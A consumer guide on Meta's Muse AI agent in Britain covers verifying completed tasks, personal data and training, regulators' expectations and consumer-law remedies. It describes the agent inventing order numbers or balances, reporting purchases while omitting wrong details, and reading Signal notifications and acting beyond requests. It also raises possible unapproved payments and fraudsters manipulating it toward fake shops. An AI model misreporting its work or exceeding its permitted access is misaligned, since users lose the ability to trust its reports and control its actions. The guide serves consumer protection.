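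Users can check a finished task against evidence that Muse didn't write. Asking Muse "are you sure?" only produces more text from the same model. Asking for the order number is better if the user then looks it up on the shop's website, because an invented number won't bring up an order.

| Task | Good evidence that it is done | Evidence that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Online order | The order appears in the shop account, or the shop has emailed a confirmation | A pending card payment |
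| Train or flight | The booking reference opens the booking on the seller's or airline's website | A quoted fare or a full basket |
| Email | The message is in the Sent folder | A finished draft |
| Refund | The money is in the bank account | The shop's promise to pay |
| Cancelled subscription | The supplier has confirmed the end date | A submitted cancellation form |

A pending payment and the activity log are both weak evidence that an order went through. The payment can stay pending after the order fails, and the log may correctly record that Muse pressed the order button even if the shop then rejects the order.

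It is safer for users to open the confirmation email themselves than to have Muse find it in a connected inbox. It is safer still to go to the shop's website without using the links in the email, since fraudsters send fake order confirmations too.

The same approach works for a message about an order nobody placed. The user can check the shop account and card transactions. If the order appears in neither, Muse probably made it up. It's safer to check before asking Muse to cancel the order, because it might cancel a real one instead.

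A British user who sees a bank balance in the chat can check it against their banking app. The UK version reportedly can't read balances, so a correct figure probably came from an email or a notification. A wrong figure was either made up or belongs to someone else. The user can't tell which, so a wrong figure is worth screenshotting and reporting to Meta.

### The job is done but a detail is wrong

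An order can go through and produce a genuine confirmation email but still have the wrong size, date or address. The published tests offer little evidence of how often this happens, perhaps because reviewers can report a failed checkout the same day but may have to wait days for a delivery to discover that the item is wrong.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *Silicon Santa and the art of outsourcing Christmas shopping* (2026) points out that shoppers can still check the basket before they approve a purchase. Checking again afterwards catches different mistakes, such as an old address the shop filled in from the customer's account.

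In an invented example, a woman asks Muse to buy her nephew a blue raincoat in size 7 to 8 for under £35 and have it delivered to his grandmother's house by 18 December. Muse reports that it has bought a blue raincoat for £32 and that it will arrive on the 17th. The confirmation email matches those details, but it also shows that the coat is size 5 to 6 and will be delivered to the woman's own address.

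She would probably miss both errors if she checked the email against Muse's message, because the message didn't mention size or address. She should compare the email with her original request instead, one condition at a time. This takes less than a minute and is best done straight away, since many shops let customers change or cancel an order only until they start packing it.

Other jobs need the same comparison. People most often need to check the date and direction of travel on a train booking, and the recipient of an email. A calendar entry can have the right day and time but the wrong week, and there is no confirmation email to check it against.

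### Muse does more than the user asked

The Signal reminder is the clearest example. The problem was that the employee hadn't asked Muse for it and didn't know Muse could see the message. Muse didn't claim anything false or spend any money, and the reminder may even have been helpful if she had forgotten to reply.

Meta designed Muse to make suggestions, so an unexpected one isn't necessarily a fault. That depends on where Muse got the information. If Muse mentions a dentist's appointment and the user has connected their calendar, there is nothing to investigate. If they haven't connected it, they should check the activity log for anything Muse opened that the job didn't require. Meta describes the log as complete, but the Reuters tests don't show whether it lists every notification Muse reads.

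Checking the list of connected accounts isn't enough, because Muse read Signal through a phone permission and Signal would never have appeared there. Android's settings include a list of apps that may read notifications, usually under special app access, though the wording varies by manufacturer. British users should check whether Muse is on it, as the default that Meta's employees found in the US may apply here too. If they remove Muse from the list, they lose some reminders and suggestions, but they also keep the agent away from security codes that banks send by text. Recent versions of Android already try to hide these codes from other apps.

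Users can also set Signal to leave names and message text out of its notifications, which hides them from any app that reads notifications, including Muse.

On a Mac, the relevant permissions are accessibility and screen recording, in the privacy settings. Apple updated macOS in the week of Paul's report, after a columnist for Inc. magazine accused Muse of reading private chats in the Messages app. Bot Mutiny reports that the update restricts access through the accessibility permission and adds permissions specifically for agents, so installing it is a sensible first step for anyone with the Mac app.

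In a case like the birthday photos, users can limit Muse's access before the task starts. Someone who wants to know which toys appear in a picture can send Muse that picture instead of connecting their whole photo library. This is less convenient with 40 pictures, but Muse can't open the rest of the library.

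## How Muse uses personal data and what the ICO expects

Meta says it doesn't share British users' Muse conversations, or the data on their virtual computers, with its advertising systems. It also says users can go to Settings at any time to stop Meta from using their interactions to train and improve its AI. KBY Technologies reported both statements on launch day and noted that they are Meta's own claims rather than independent findings.

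An invented example helps show what the promises cover. Ruth emails her friend Owen to say she would love to come to dinner on Saturday. She adds that her doctor has just told her she has coeliac disease, so she can't eat gluten, and asks Owen not to tell her mother yet. Ruth doesn't know that Owen has connected his inbox to Muse.

### Where the email goes

Ruth's email arrives at Owen's email provider as usual. When he asks Muse to plan the dinner, Muse passes the email's text through his virtual computer to the language model. It is unclear whether the servers that run the model keep the text, or for how long. Muse may also read the email without a specific request, for example if Owen has a weekly planner that checks his inbox.

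Muse may then remember that Ruth can't eat gluten. Meta (2026) said at the US launch that Muse can act on details a person has mentioned only once, such as friends' dietary restrictions. This would save Owen from having to remember Ruth's diet when he invites her again in March. But the memory is a new record about Ruth's health, and it may remain after Owen deletes her email.

A short saved memory can also leave out context. If Muse stores the diagnosis but not the request to keep it secret, it might reveal the diagnosis when explaining the gluten-free menu in an invitation that also goes to Ruth's mother. The BBC's technology editor found some of Muse's replies embarrassing, so Owen should read the invitation before approving it.

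Owen and anyone else who can unlock his phone and open the app can see all this. Meta can technically access the ordinary virtual computer too, but it is unclear when its staff may do so. It is also unclear whether people review samples of Muse conversations to improve models, as happens at many AI companies. Neither promise rules out human review, and contractors have already placed some of Muse's phone calls in the US.

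### What the advertising promise leaves out

Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that Meta made the same promise about conversations at the US launch. The promise matters because in December 2025 Meta began using people's chats with its ordinary assistant, Meta AI, to choose adverts in most countries, though it left out the UK at first. If Meta keeps its promise about Muse, Ruth's email won't cause Owen to see adverts for gluten-free bread.

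He may still see them because of what he buys. Suppose Muse orders gluten-free flour from a supermarket. The supermarket learns what Owen bought, when, and where he lives. Many retailers report purchases to Meta to measure how well their adverts work. They do this through code on their web pages or from their own servers, often with a scrambled version of the customer's email address that Meta can match to a Facebook account.

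Meta could use a report from the supermarket's server for advertising without breaking the promise as worded, because the report doesn't come from Owen's conversations or virtual computer. It is unclear which of Muse's British partners send Meta such reports, or whether Meta excludes orders that Muse placed.

British rules also generally require consent for advertising cookies. Muse has its own browser, so the cookie choices Owen made in his usual browser don't carry over. If Muse clicks "accept all" to reach the flour listing, it agrees to tracking that Owen never considered. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on AI in online advertising, confirms that the cookie rules still apply and says automation should help communicate people's choices, including when they withdraw consent. Owen can add "reject optional cookies" to his requests.

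People can connect Instagram to Muse, and Meta chooses Instagram adverts partly from what people do there. If Muse searches Instagram for gluten-free recipes, it is also unclear whether Meta treats the search as private Muse data or as ordinary Instagram activity.

The ICO warns that advertising systems may combine conversations, behaviour and other signals to infer things people never disclosed and wouldn't expect a company to work out. These inferences can also be wrong. If Owen buys gluten-free food to cook for Ruth, a system could infer that he has coeliac disease.

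The promise doesn't stop Meta from putting paid recommendations in Muse either. If Meta introduces sponsored products, the ICO expects people to be able to recognise them as advertising and understand how their requests affect which ones they see.

### Whether Meta can train its models on the email

Training is probably on by default, since Meta tells users they can switch it off, but launch coverage doesn't state the default. Meta used an opt-out approach in Britain in 2024, when it began training its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they objected. Unlike Ruth's email, those posts were already public.

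It is also unclear what counts as an interaction. The word could cover only Owen's requests and Muse's replies, or everything Muse reads while doing a job. Even the narrower meaning could include Ruth's diagnosis, because Muse might mention it when explaining the menu to Owen.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has shown that this concern is realistic. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, reported that several companies had planned to train AI on data their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. After talks with the DPC, the companies committed not to do this. The DPC called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and found that it broke the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

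The statement doesn't name the companies. Meta could be one of them, because the Irish regulator supervises it on behalf of the EU. Even if it is, the commitments wouldn't protect Owen or Ruth, because the regulator secured them for the European Economic Area (the EU and its close neighbours), which the UK has left. The UK GDPR, Britain's version of the law, is still very similar, so the ICO could reach the same conclusion, but it hasn't announced one about Muse.

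Owen should switch training off before he connects his inbox. Doing it later should stop Meta from using new interactions, but it probably won't remove what a model has already learned. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and there is no dependable way to find and remove the effect of one email. Regulators and companies disagree about whether a model can contain personal data, which matters because people can ask a company to erase personal data only if the company holds it. *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO set out its position on this in October.

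### How to delete it

No single button is likely to remove all the information that came from Ruth's email. The table lists where that information may end up. Meta says that Muse can forget things on request and that users can switch off training. The rest of the table is based on how email, shops and AI models normally work.

| Information | How Owen can remove it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
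| Ruth's email | Delete it from the inbox and the bin | Muse's memory, and Ruth's own copy |
| The chat about dinner | Delete the chat | Muse's memory, and any files it made |
| The memory of Ruth's diet | Tell Muse to forget it | The email, which Muse could read again |
| The menu and shopping list | Delete the files | The order at the supermarket |
| The supermarket order | Ask the supermarket to erase it | Records the supermarket must keep, and any report it sent to Meta |
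| Text Meta has used for training | Switch training off to protect later text | What the model has already learned |

If Owen tells Muse to forget Ruth's diet but leaves her email in a connected inbox, Muse may read the email during its next job and store the information again. It is safer to delete the email or disconnect the inbox before clearing the memory.

Owen could then ask Muse in a new chat what information it has about Ruth. If the answer still mentions gluten, Muse has kept at least some of what it stored. An answer that doesn't mention gluten proves little, because Muse may leave out details it has stored. A list of saved memories in the settings would be better evidence.

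If the settings aren't enough, Owen has a legal right to ask Meta for a copy of his personal data or to ask it to erase the data. Meta normally has a month to respond, or up to three months if the request is complex. The right to erasure has exceptions, but Meta would have to explain a refusal, and Owen could complain to the ICO for free.

### The ICO's statement and the voluntary scheme

The ICO responded on the day of the launch. In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold wrote that agents could save people time and help the economy grow, but that companies must build in privacy from the start. Before the launch, the ICO had told Meta that users and the wider public must be able to "meaningfully understand and control how their personal data is used".

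Arnold wrote that Meta was responsible for making sure its products fully comply. He didn't approve Muse or accuse Meta of breaking the law. Meta has committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which will let the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops.

The statement doesn't specify how often Meta will report, what figures it will include, how long the scheme will last or whether the public will see any results. Because the scheme is voluntary, Meta could probably leave it, or submit a report with little detail, without facing a fine for that alone. The scheme also doesn't require Meta to get the ICO's permission before changing Muse.

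Data protection law applies in full whether or not Meta cooperates with the scheme. The ICO can order a company to hand over information, and knowingly giving a false answer is a crime. The ICO can also inspect how a company handles data, order it to stop, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Meta, 4% would be several billion pounds.

The scheme's main advantage is speed, because regular reports could help the ICO notice a problem sooner, while Meta may change Muse several times before a formal investigation has finished collecting documents. The drawback is that Meta has a lot of influence over what the ICO sees. Reports of the Signal reminder and the mysterious bank balances became public through internal posts that Reuters obtained. A useful scheme would cover such incidents, including their number and how many people they affected.

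The ICO has worked with Meta in a similar way before. Stan reported in October that, after two years of scrutiny, ten AI developers including Meta had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. The changes include clearer information and stronger ways for people to use their rights, and the ICO is monitoring whether the companies deliver them. The ICO sometimes goes beyond voluntary commitments, and it is formally investigating an eleventh company, Elon Musk's xAI, over its Grok chatbot.

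### What the ICO expects from companies that make agents

Alongside its statement, the ICO published a notice titled *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data protection responsibilities*. According to KBY Technologies, the notice says that agents may access other people's information as well as the user's. In it, the ICO tells companies to provide privacy "by design and default" and warns that it will act if they rush products to market without meaningful controls for users.

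Privacy by design means planning privacy protections while building the product. Privacy by default means that a product uses only the data each purpose needs, even if the user never opens the settings. Muse can reportedly read Android notifications by default, which is hard to reconcile with privacy by default. A setting that stayed off until the user needed it would fit better. The same argument applies to training, because Muse can plan Owen's dinner without Meta training its models on his chats.

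The ICO published a report on agents in January, which it said was not formal guidance. According to Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington, the report advises companies not to describe their purposes so broadly that they cover every possible use, and not to process personal information "just because" it may be useful someday. It also advises them to let users choose which tools and databases an agent can reach, and to consider requiring human approval before the agent accesses personal information.

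Muse follows some of this advice, since users choose which accounts to connect and how much access each one gets. Its memory is harder to assess. Meta could argue that remembering details for later is the whole purpose of a personal agent and that Owen wants this, but the same argument would let a company justify storing almost anything in an inbox. A reasonable compromise would be for Muse to store Ruth's dietary details until Saturday, then ask Owen whether to keep them longer.

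In its January report, the ICO also thought it unlikely that making users responsible for controlling an agent would work in every case, so suppliers may have to build in strong controls before launch. This weakens any defence that Owen could have found the right switch if he had looked.

More detailed rules are still to come. On 8 October the ICO opened a call for evidence asking companies and experts how they apply the law to agents. The 37-page document covers six themes, including security, transparency and who is responsible for an agent's use of data (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The document isn't binding, but it will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

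The call closed four days before Muse reached Britain, and the ICO expects to publish guidance in spring 2027. Until then, Meta has to follow existing law without a detailed code for agents. That leaves some questions open to honest disagreement, but Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, told developers that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan reported.

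### People who write to a Muse user

Ruth is in a weaker position than Owen, who chose Muse, agreed to its terms and can change its settings. She only emailed a friend, and she has none of the controls Meta has described.

Owen probably hasn't broken data protection law by letting Muse read her email, because the law exempts people who handle information for purely personal or household reasons. That exemption doesn't cover Meta, and it may not cover Owen if he connects a work inbox. His employer is responsible for the customer and staff details in that inbox, and may forbid him to share them with an outside agent.

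Defenders of agents can point out that Ruth never controlled what happened to her email after she sent it. Owen could have forwarded it, and his email provider already scans messages for spam. A human assistant might have read it. If Muse reads the email once to plan a dinner and does not store it, the intrusion is not much greater than in those cases.

The comparison is weaker when Muse remembers the diagnosis for months. It is weaker still if Meta uses the diagnosis to train a model, because that serves Meta's purposes rather than helping with Owen's dinner. The number of people involved also matters. If 100,000 users each connected an inbox with messages from 200 people, Muse could reach messages from up to 20 million people, though the actual number would be lower because many people would appear in several inboxes.

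Ruth's case is harder because it involves health information, which has extra protection under the UK GDPR. Companies often rely on a person's explicit consent to use this information, and Owen can't give that consent for Ruth. Meta might have another legal basis, but in its January report, the ICO also expects companies to tell people when an agent may use or infer such information about them, and Ruth doesn't know that Muse is involved.

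Meta could try to notify everyone who writes to a Muse user, but each notice would reveal that the person they wrote to uses Muse. Meta would also have to collect contact details for millions of people who have no account with it. The law allows exceptions when telling each person would take disproportionate effort, but a company relying on one must still protect people's interests and make the information public.

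Ruth can ask Meta what data it holds about her, but to answer, Meta could have to search the private inboxes of people who know her, and the results might expose their secrets. With Meta's promised Confidential VM, only the user would hold the key. That would better protect Ruth from Meta, but Meta could no longer find or correct a mistake about her.

The most practical solution is to limit what Muse keeps. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO suggests technical restrictions on sensitive information when a company can't get valid consent. Muse could use health details about other people for the current task and then discard them unless the user chose to save them. Muse would then be somewhat less convenient than Meta advertises, because remembering friends' diets, Meta's own example, would take an extra tap.

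For now, Ruth depends mostly on Owen to protect her privacy. He can tell her that he uses Muse, keep personal correspondence in an inbox he hasn't connected to it, and delete its memories about other people. She can also phone him with any news she wants to be sure an agent doesn't read.

### Which settings to check, in order

The ICO and CMA have published joint advice for people who use agents and chatbots. According to KBY Technologies, the first steps are to weigh the pros and cons and check how much the agent can do without asking, while later steps cover privacy settings and memory. With Muse, it makes sense to check the training setting first, because switching it off may not undo earlier training.

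1. Switch off AI training in Settings before connecting any accounts.
2. Find the setting that controls when Muse asks for approval, and start with the most limited mode. The BBC's technology editor got fewer requests after giving Muse more freedom, but that can wait.
3. Connect one account. Check what Muse can read there, and whether the permission is for one task or continues afterwards. Leave out work email.
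4. Check the phone's or computer's own permissions, especially access to notifications on Android and screen recording on a Mac.
5. In the Facebook or Instagram account settings, find the option for activity that other businesses share with Meta, and disconnect it. Shops may still send their reports, but Meta should no longer link them to the account.
6. After a week, look at what Muse remembers. Correct anything wrong, and delete details about other people that it no longer needs.
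7. Check the connected accounts again every month or so, and remove any that Muse isn't using.

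## Who answers for a mistake under consumer and financial law

If Muse buys the wrong thing, the shop usually has to take it back, because British law lets people return most online purchases for any reason. Some purchases, such as train tickets, have no right of return. For those, the buyer may have a claim only against Meta, and no British court has decided such a case.

In an invented example, Gareth asks Muse for a cordless drill with a battery and charger for no more than £130. Muse finds a drill for £120 with free delivery, and Gareth approves the total. The drill arrives without a battery. The shop's page described it as "body only", meaning the battery costs extra, and Muse missed this.

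### Sending the drill back

Gareth can't easily argue that he never agreed to buy the drill, because he approved the purchase. Muse isn't a legal person, so the contract is between him and the shop.

He doesn't need that argument. The Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 let him cancel without giving a reason, so nobody needs to work out whose mistake it was. He has 14 days after delivery to tell the shop he is cancelling, then another 14 to send the drill back. The shop must refund him within 14 days of getting it back or receiving proof that he posted it. He may have to pay the return postage, and the shop can reduce the refund if he has used the drill rather than just inspected it.

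Many of the other things people buy through Muse don't come with this right:

| Purchase | 14-day right to cancel? | What the buyer can rely on instead |
|---|---|---|
| Drill, boots or raincoat | Yes | Not needed |
| Fresh food | No | The supermarket's own refund policy |
| Engraved or made-to-measure gift | No | The shop's duties if the gift is faulty |
| Make-up with a hygiene seal | Only if the seal is unbroken | The shop's duties if the product is faulty |
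| Train or plane ticket | No | The ticket's refund conditions |
| Hotel room for particular dates | No | The booking's cancellation terms |
| Second-hand item from a private seller | No | The seller's duty to describe it accurately |

The shop has further duties if the mistake was its own. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, goods must match their description and be of satisfactory quality and fit for their purpose. If the page had promised a battery, Gareth would have 30 days to reject the drill for a full refund, and the shop would have to pay for the return. After 30 days, he would usually have to let the shop try a repair or replacement first.

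Gareth therefore needs to know what the page said. The best evidence is a screenshot, preferably from the day of the order, because shops edit their listings.

### Getting the money back through the card

Gareth might also ask his card company for a refund. There are two ways to do this, but neither is likely to help with the drill, because the shop sent exactly what Muse ordered.

The first is chargeback, in which the customer's bank asks the shop's bank to reverse a payment. The card networks' rules allow it for debit and credit cards, usually within 120 days. People can use it when goods never arrive or don't match their description. It could also help Gareth if he returned the drill and the shop didn't refund him. Chargeback isn't a legal right, though, and the shop can dispute it.

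The second is section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which gives a legal right but covers only credit purchases. If the shop breaks the contract or misrepresents the goods, the customer can claim against the card company as well as the shop. The item must cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. A £120 drill would qualify, but two £60 drills in the same order wouldn't. If the page had wrongly promised a battery and the shop had then gone out of business, Gareth could claim from his credit card company instead.

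Section 75 is less certain to apply when the payment goes through a wallet, because it requires a particular connection between the customer, the card company and the shop. If Muse pays with a credit card saved in Gareth's account at the shop, that connection is the same as when he shops there himself. Shop Pay probably preserves it too, since Shopify handles the payment for the shop.

A single-use virtual card from Link, Stripe's wallet, is riskier. The virtual card pays the shop, and Link then collects the money from the customer's own card. The card company could argue that it lent Gareth money to pay Link and has no connection with the shop. His bank might also direct a chargeback request to Link, since it wouldn't have paid the shop directly. The outcome would depend on how Link arranges the payments and on the contracts between the companies. British users probably can't use Link with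 Muse yet, but if that changes, it would be worth checking how these protections apply before buying something expensive.

If the card company refuses a claim, the customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman deals with financial firms, so it probably can't consider a complaint that Muse misread a product page.

### When only Meta is left

Now suppose Gareth asked for train tickets, and Muse bought £120 of non-refundable ones for the wrong Saturday. The ticket seller supplied what Muse ordered, so it hasn't broken the contract. Gareth can't cancel under the 2013 regulations, and neither chargeback nor section 75 covers a mistake by software acting for him. His remaining option is a claim against Meta.

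Meta accepts more responsibility for Muse's mistakes in Britain than in America. Politico compared the two sets of terms in *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent exposes it to more liability* (Bambridge, 2026) and found that the UK terms give consumers far more protection.

The CMA's talks with Meta before the launch may be part of the reason. In its *CMA statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the regulator wrote that it had wanted the terms to reflect consumers' statutory rights, but it didn't identify the clauses that Meta changed. Politico's comparison doesn't show them either, because it compares the British terms with the American ones, not with the British terms before the talks. Given what the CMA asked for, the changes probably concern refunds, responsibility for mistakes or limits on compensation.

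The Consumer Rights Act applies whatever terms Meta writes. A company that contracts to provide a service must use reasonable care and skill, and its terms can't remove that duty. Unfair terms don't bind consumers. If Link ever offers its agent wallet in Britain, the same fairness test would apply to its term making customers responsible for whatever their agent buys.

Gareth would have to show that Meta broke a duty to him and that this caused his loss. He should keep:

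- his original request
- the approval screen and the log of what Muse did
- the shop's confirmation
- a copy of the terms as they stood on the day

He could then complain to Meta and, if it refused to pay, use the small claims process. British consumers can generally sue in their own courts even if the company is based abroad.

A claim over the drill would hardly be worth making. He can get the £120 back from the shop, so his loss is a few pounds of postage. His loss on the tickets could be the full £120, less anything he recovers by exchanging them.

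### A payment the user never approved

The rules favour Gareth much more if somebody steals his card number and spends £120. He didn't authorise that payment, so under the Payment Services Regulations 2017 his bank must normally refund him by the end of the next working day. The bank can delay if it has good reason to suspect him of fraud. He should report the payment as soon as he notices it, and within 13 months at the latest.

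The bank also can't refuse just because the thief entered the right card details. It has to show that Gareth authorised the payment.

This protection doesn't usually apply if a fraudster tricks Muse into recommending a fake shop and Gareth approves the purchase, because he authorised the payment even though he was deceived. Chargeback could help if the goods never arrive, and so could section 75 if he used a credit card and the item cost enough to qualify. The rules requiring banks to reimburse many fraud victims cover bank transfers, not card purchases.

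Someone who sees a payment they don't recognise should check Muse's log before contacting the bank. If Muse asked for approval and they gave it by mistake, they shouldn't report the payment as unauthorised, but they can cancel the order or complain to the seller. If the log shows no approval, they should save a copy of the log, since Meta tells British users that every purchase requires their approval.

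### What the CMA expects of Meta

Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said that despite the new terms, the regulator now needed "to examine carefully how Muse actually works in practice" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*). The CMA is still in talks with Meta and says it will act if it has concerns.

The CMA wrote in its statement that people must get the right information when they sign up for an agent and while they use it. They should be able to tell what will happen if they give it more access or freedom. The terms must match the marketing and contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta would struggle to meet that standard if it advertised Muse as a shopper people could trust but used the small print to make users responsible for every error.

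Besides the joint tips with the ICO, the CMA advises consumers in its statement to keep checking an agent's settings after signing up, and suggests that some may prefer to start slowly. The regulators have also set up an online form where people can report their experiences with Muse and other agents. These reports help the regulators spot patterns, but someone who wants their £120 back still has to pursue the shop, the card company or Meta.

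In its 9 March guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the CMA explains that the same law applies whether a business deals with customers through staff or software. It tells businesses not to exaggerate what their agents can do, and to train them to respect customers' rights, such as the right to cancel. According to *When AI Acts* (Chan, 2026), businesses must also keep checking that their agents work correctly, and they remain responsible even if another company built the agents.

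Shops have to follow the guidance too. If Muse asks a shop's chatbot whether the drill comes with a battery and the chatbot wrongly says yes, the shop can't blame the software company that made the chatbot. If the chatbot answers correctly but Muse tells Gareth the opposite, the guidance gives the CMA a basis for holding Meta responsible. Gareth may need a record of the conversation between the two programs to find out which company to complain to.

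Chan reports two risks relevant to Muse from a research paper that the CMA published alongside the guidance. An agent could steer people towards choices that benefit the company running it, and people could rely on it so much that they stop checking its work. Ingham reported before the UK launch that Meta takes a fee based on transactions Muse helps to make, so Meta has a financial interest in what people buy. This doesn't prove that Muse favours shops that pay more, but it is a good reason for the CMA to test Muse's recommendations as well as read the terms.

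The CMA can use its direct enforcement powers against conduct by AI agents and fine a company up to 10% of its global annual turnover, according to the law firm HSF Kramer in *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). For Meta, the maximum fine would be more than £10 billion. The CMA can also order a company to compensate customers.

So far, the CMA's fines have been far below the maximum. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), a progress report by the CMA's head of consumer protection, reports over £11.8 million in fines and over £2.3 million in redress since April. By October, the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new powers, including one into Trainline, a Muse partner. It had settled seven cases since April. Meta would probably pay less than the maximum too, but the CMA does use these powers.

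### Why Muse can't read British bank accounts

On the day Muse launched, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The FCA made clear that a company can't avoid financial regulation by calling itself a technology provider, because whether the rules apply depends on what its agent does.

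*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists the activities that may require FCA authorisation: payment services, financial promotions, certain information services, credit broking and financial advice. An agent that explains how mortgages work probably doesn't need authorisation, but one that recommends a particular mortgage to a particular person or arranges the loan might. The FCA also warned that a product that doesn't need authorisation at launch may need it after an update.

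Meta has held back Muse's British banking features for now. According to Faisal, the company said it would connect Muse to UK banking services only after talking to regulators and getting any licences it needed. The timing suggests the FCA influenced this decision, though Meta may also have wanted to test the features for longer. A licence would give customers more protection, because authorised firms have to meet the FCA's standards and customers can often take complaints about them to the ombudsman.

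Muse can already make purchases in Britain, but it is unclear whether this means Meta provides a payment service. It may not, if companies such as Shopify and the card networks handle the payment and Muse only fills in the checkout. The FCA's general warning to companies building AI agents didn't settle this. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that the FCA will use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without permission.

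The FCA asked banks to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent or made from a wallet that an agent controls. Banks also need to work out how to recognise an agent and how to check what its user has allowed it to do. Until they do, two banks could treat the same Muse purchase differently.

According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's separate guidance for consumers says that people can approve each transaction or let an agent act within set limits, and should find out what protection they have before anything goes wrong. An FCA review from July found that about nine million UK adults ask AI apps financial questions, but only around two in five could correctly identify how they were protected, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*.

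### The regulators' letter to ministers

Eight days before the launch, the CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to the Chancellor, two secretaries of state and the minister for AI about personal AI agents. According to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF, 2026), through which the four regulators work together, the letter described their joint work and what they expected from companies launching agents.

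*Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that companies' "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators", but the quotation doesn't identify the companies. The CMA wrote only that it had talked to Meta for several weeks after learning of the launch plans, so it's unclear whether Meta was one of the companies that engaged early.

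In October the regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which sets out how existing law already applies to agents. An earlier DRCF paper, from March, also found gaps in the law. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* explains that one agent can fall under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at the same time, and that rules written for separate sectors don't always fit together. If Muse bought Gareth's £120 tickets because it misread a private email, then paid through a wallet, he might have to deal with three regulators' rules to get his money back.

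Loosemore also points out a gap in public services, where he knows of no senior figure in government who has published a position on agents that use these services on behalf of citizens. A wrong answer on a benefits form could cost someone far more than £120, and there would be no purchase to return for a refund.

### Questions no court or regulator has answered

The first is what an approval covers. Meta says users are "in control at every step", as Faisal reports, and calls connecting Muse to other apps an "act of trust". It could argue that Gareth had the chance to check the train date and approved it. The CMA puts more of the burden on suppliers, because they know more than their customers about how an agent works and where it fails. The answer may depend on whether the approval screen clearly showed the wrong date. If it did, Meta has a good argument, but if it showed only "two tickets,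 £120", Gareth approved a price without seeing the mistake.

How careful an agent has to be is also uncertain. Reasonable care allows for some mistakes, since even a good human assistant sometimes books the wrong day. A court could compare Muse with a human assistant, other agents or what Meta promised in its advertising. A paying subscriber is in a stronger position than a free user, who may first have to show that they had a contract for a service. The fee Meta takes from shops might help a free user show this, but nobody has tested the argument.

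Muse might also ignore Meta's rule and pay with a saved card without asking. Gareth could argue that he never consented and that the bank must refund him. The bank could reply that he chose to give Muse access to an account with a working card in it. The 2017 regulations depend on the customer's consent, but they weren't designed for software that decides when to buy.

Pricing errors are harder still. Suppose a shop lists a £1,200 drill for £12 by mistake, and Muse buys it. Under English law, a buyer who knows that the price is a mistake generally can't hold the seller to it. Gareth might not have known if he saw only a request to approve £12. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 case about two cryptocurrency trading programs, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew. British courts don't have to follow that decision, and it would be hard to apply to Muse because nobody at Meta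 wrote a rule about the price of drills.

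## How Muse changes after launch and where it goes next

Meta can change how Muse behaves without updating the app on the user's phone. The language model and virtual computer run in Meta's cloud, so Muse's skills, faults and approval rules can change overnight. The app store's update history shows only when the app itself changed.

### What has changed since September

Meta changed Muse fastest in the first two weeks after launch. By 22 September it had released the Mac app in the US and opened its connector platform to outside developers, according to ClawBeat's *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1. Here's the Operating Manual Nobody Wrote* (2026). Connectors link Muse to outside accounts, and Meta reviews those built by other companies.

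For British users, the connector platform probably matters more than the Mac app. A supermarket that isn't among Muse's partners could build a connector instead of waiting for Meta to approach it. The Week's *Muse* (2026) includes columnist Dave Lee's point that agents are only as good as the services they can use. But Meta hadn't published its fees when it opened the platform, and a shop may hesitate to join without knowing what each sale will cost.

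The table compares the US and UK versions. An "unclear" date means only that the feature's first appearance is hard to pin down.

| Feature | In the US | In the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | By 22 September | Reportedly only to US businesses |
| Mac app | By 22 September | Not among the launch options |
| Connectors from outside developers | Platform open by 22 September | Unclear which ones work |
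| Shop Pay | Agreement reported on 22 September | From 24 November |
| Custom Spaces | Unclear | From 24 November |
| British voices | Unclear | From 24 November |
| Muse Wonder models | Promised on 12 October for "soon" | Unclear |

The early burst of new features is a poor guide to Meta's long-term pace. The Shopify checkout was already in the app's code on launch day, which suggests Meta had built some of these features before September and released them in stages. British users got most of them at once, along with eleven weeks of fixes.

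### More countries, but when will Ireland get Muse?

Muse is now in at least seven countries. Hutchinson lists the US, Canada, Japan and Singapore, plus Australia, where Muse launched the week before it reached the UK. Faisal adds Mexico.

The expansion seems to have sped up in November. On the 9th, Ingham gave a user count for only the US and Canada. If Muse was available only in those two countries then, Meta opened it in the other five within fifteen days.

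The list may also hint at when British users could pay through Link. Link's wallet works with agents in five countries, according to its FAQ, and Muse is available in all of them. Muse is also available in Australia and the UK, where the wallet doesn't work with agents, and both were among the most recent countries to get Muse. Link may be a few weeks behind Muse, in which case British accounts could soon qualify. American users who pay through Link get free cover for lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases, so it would be worth checking whether that cover comes to Britain too.

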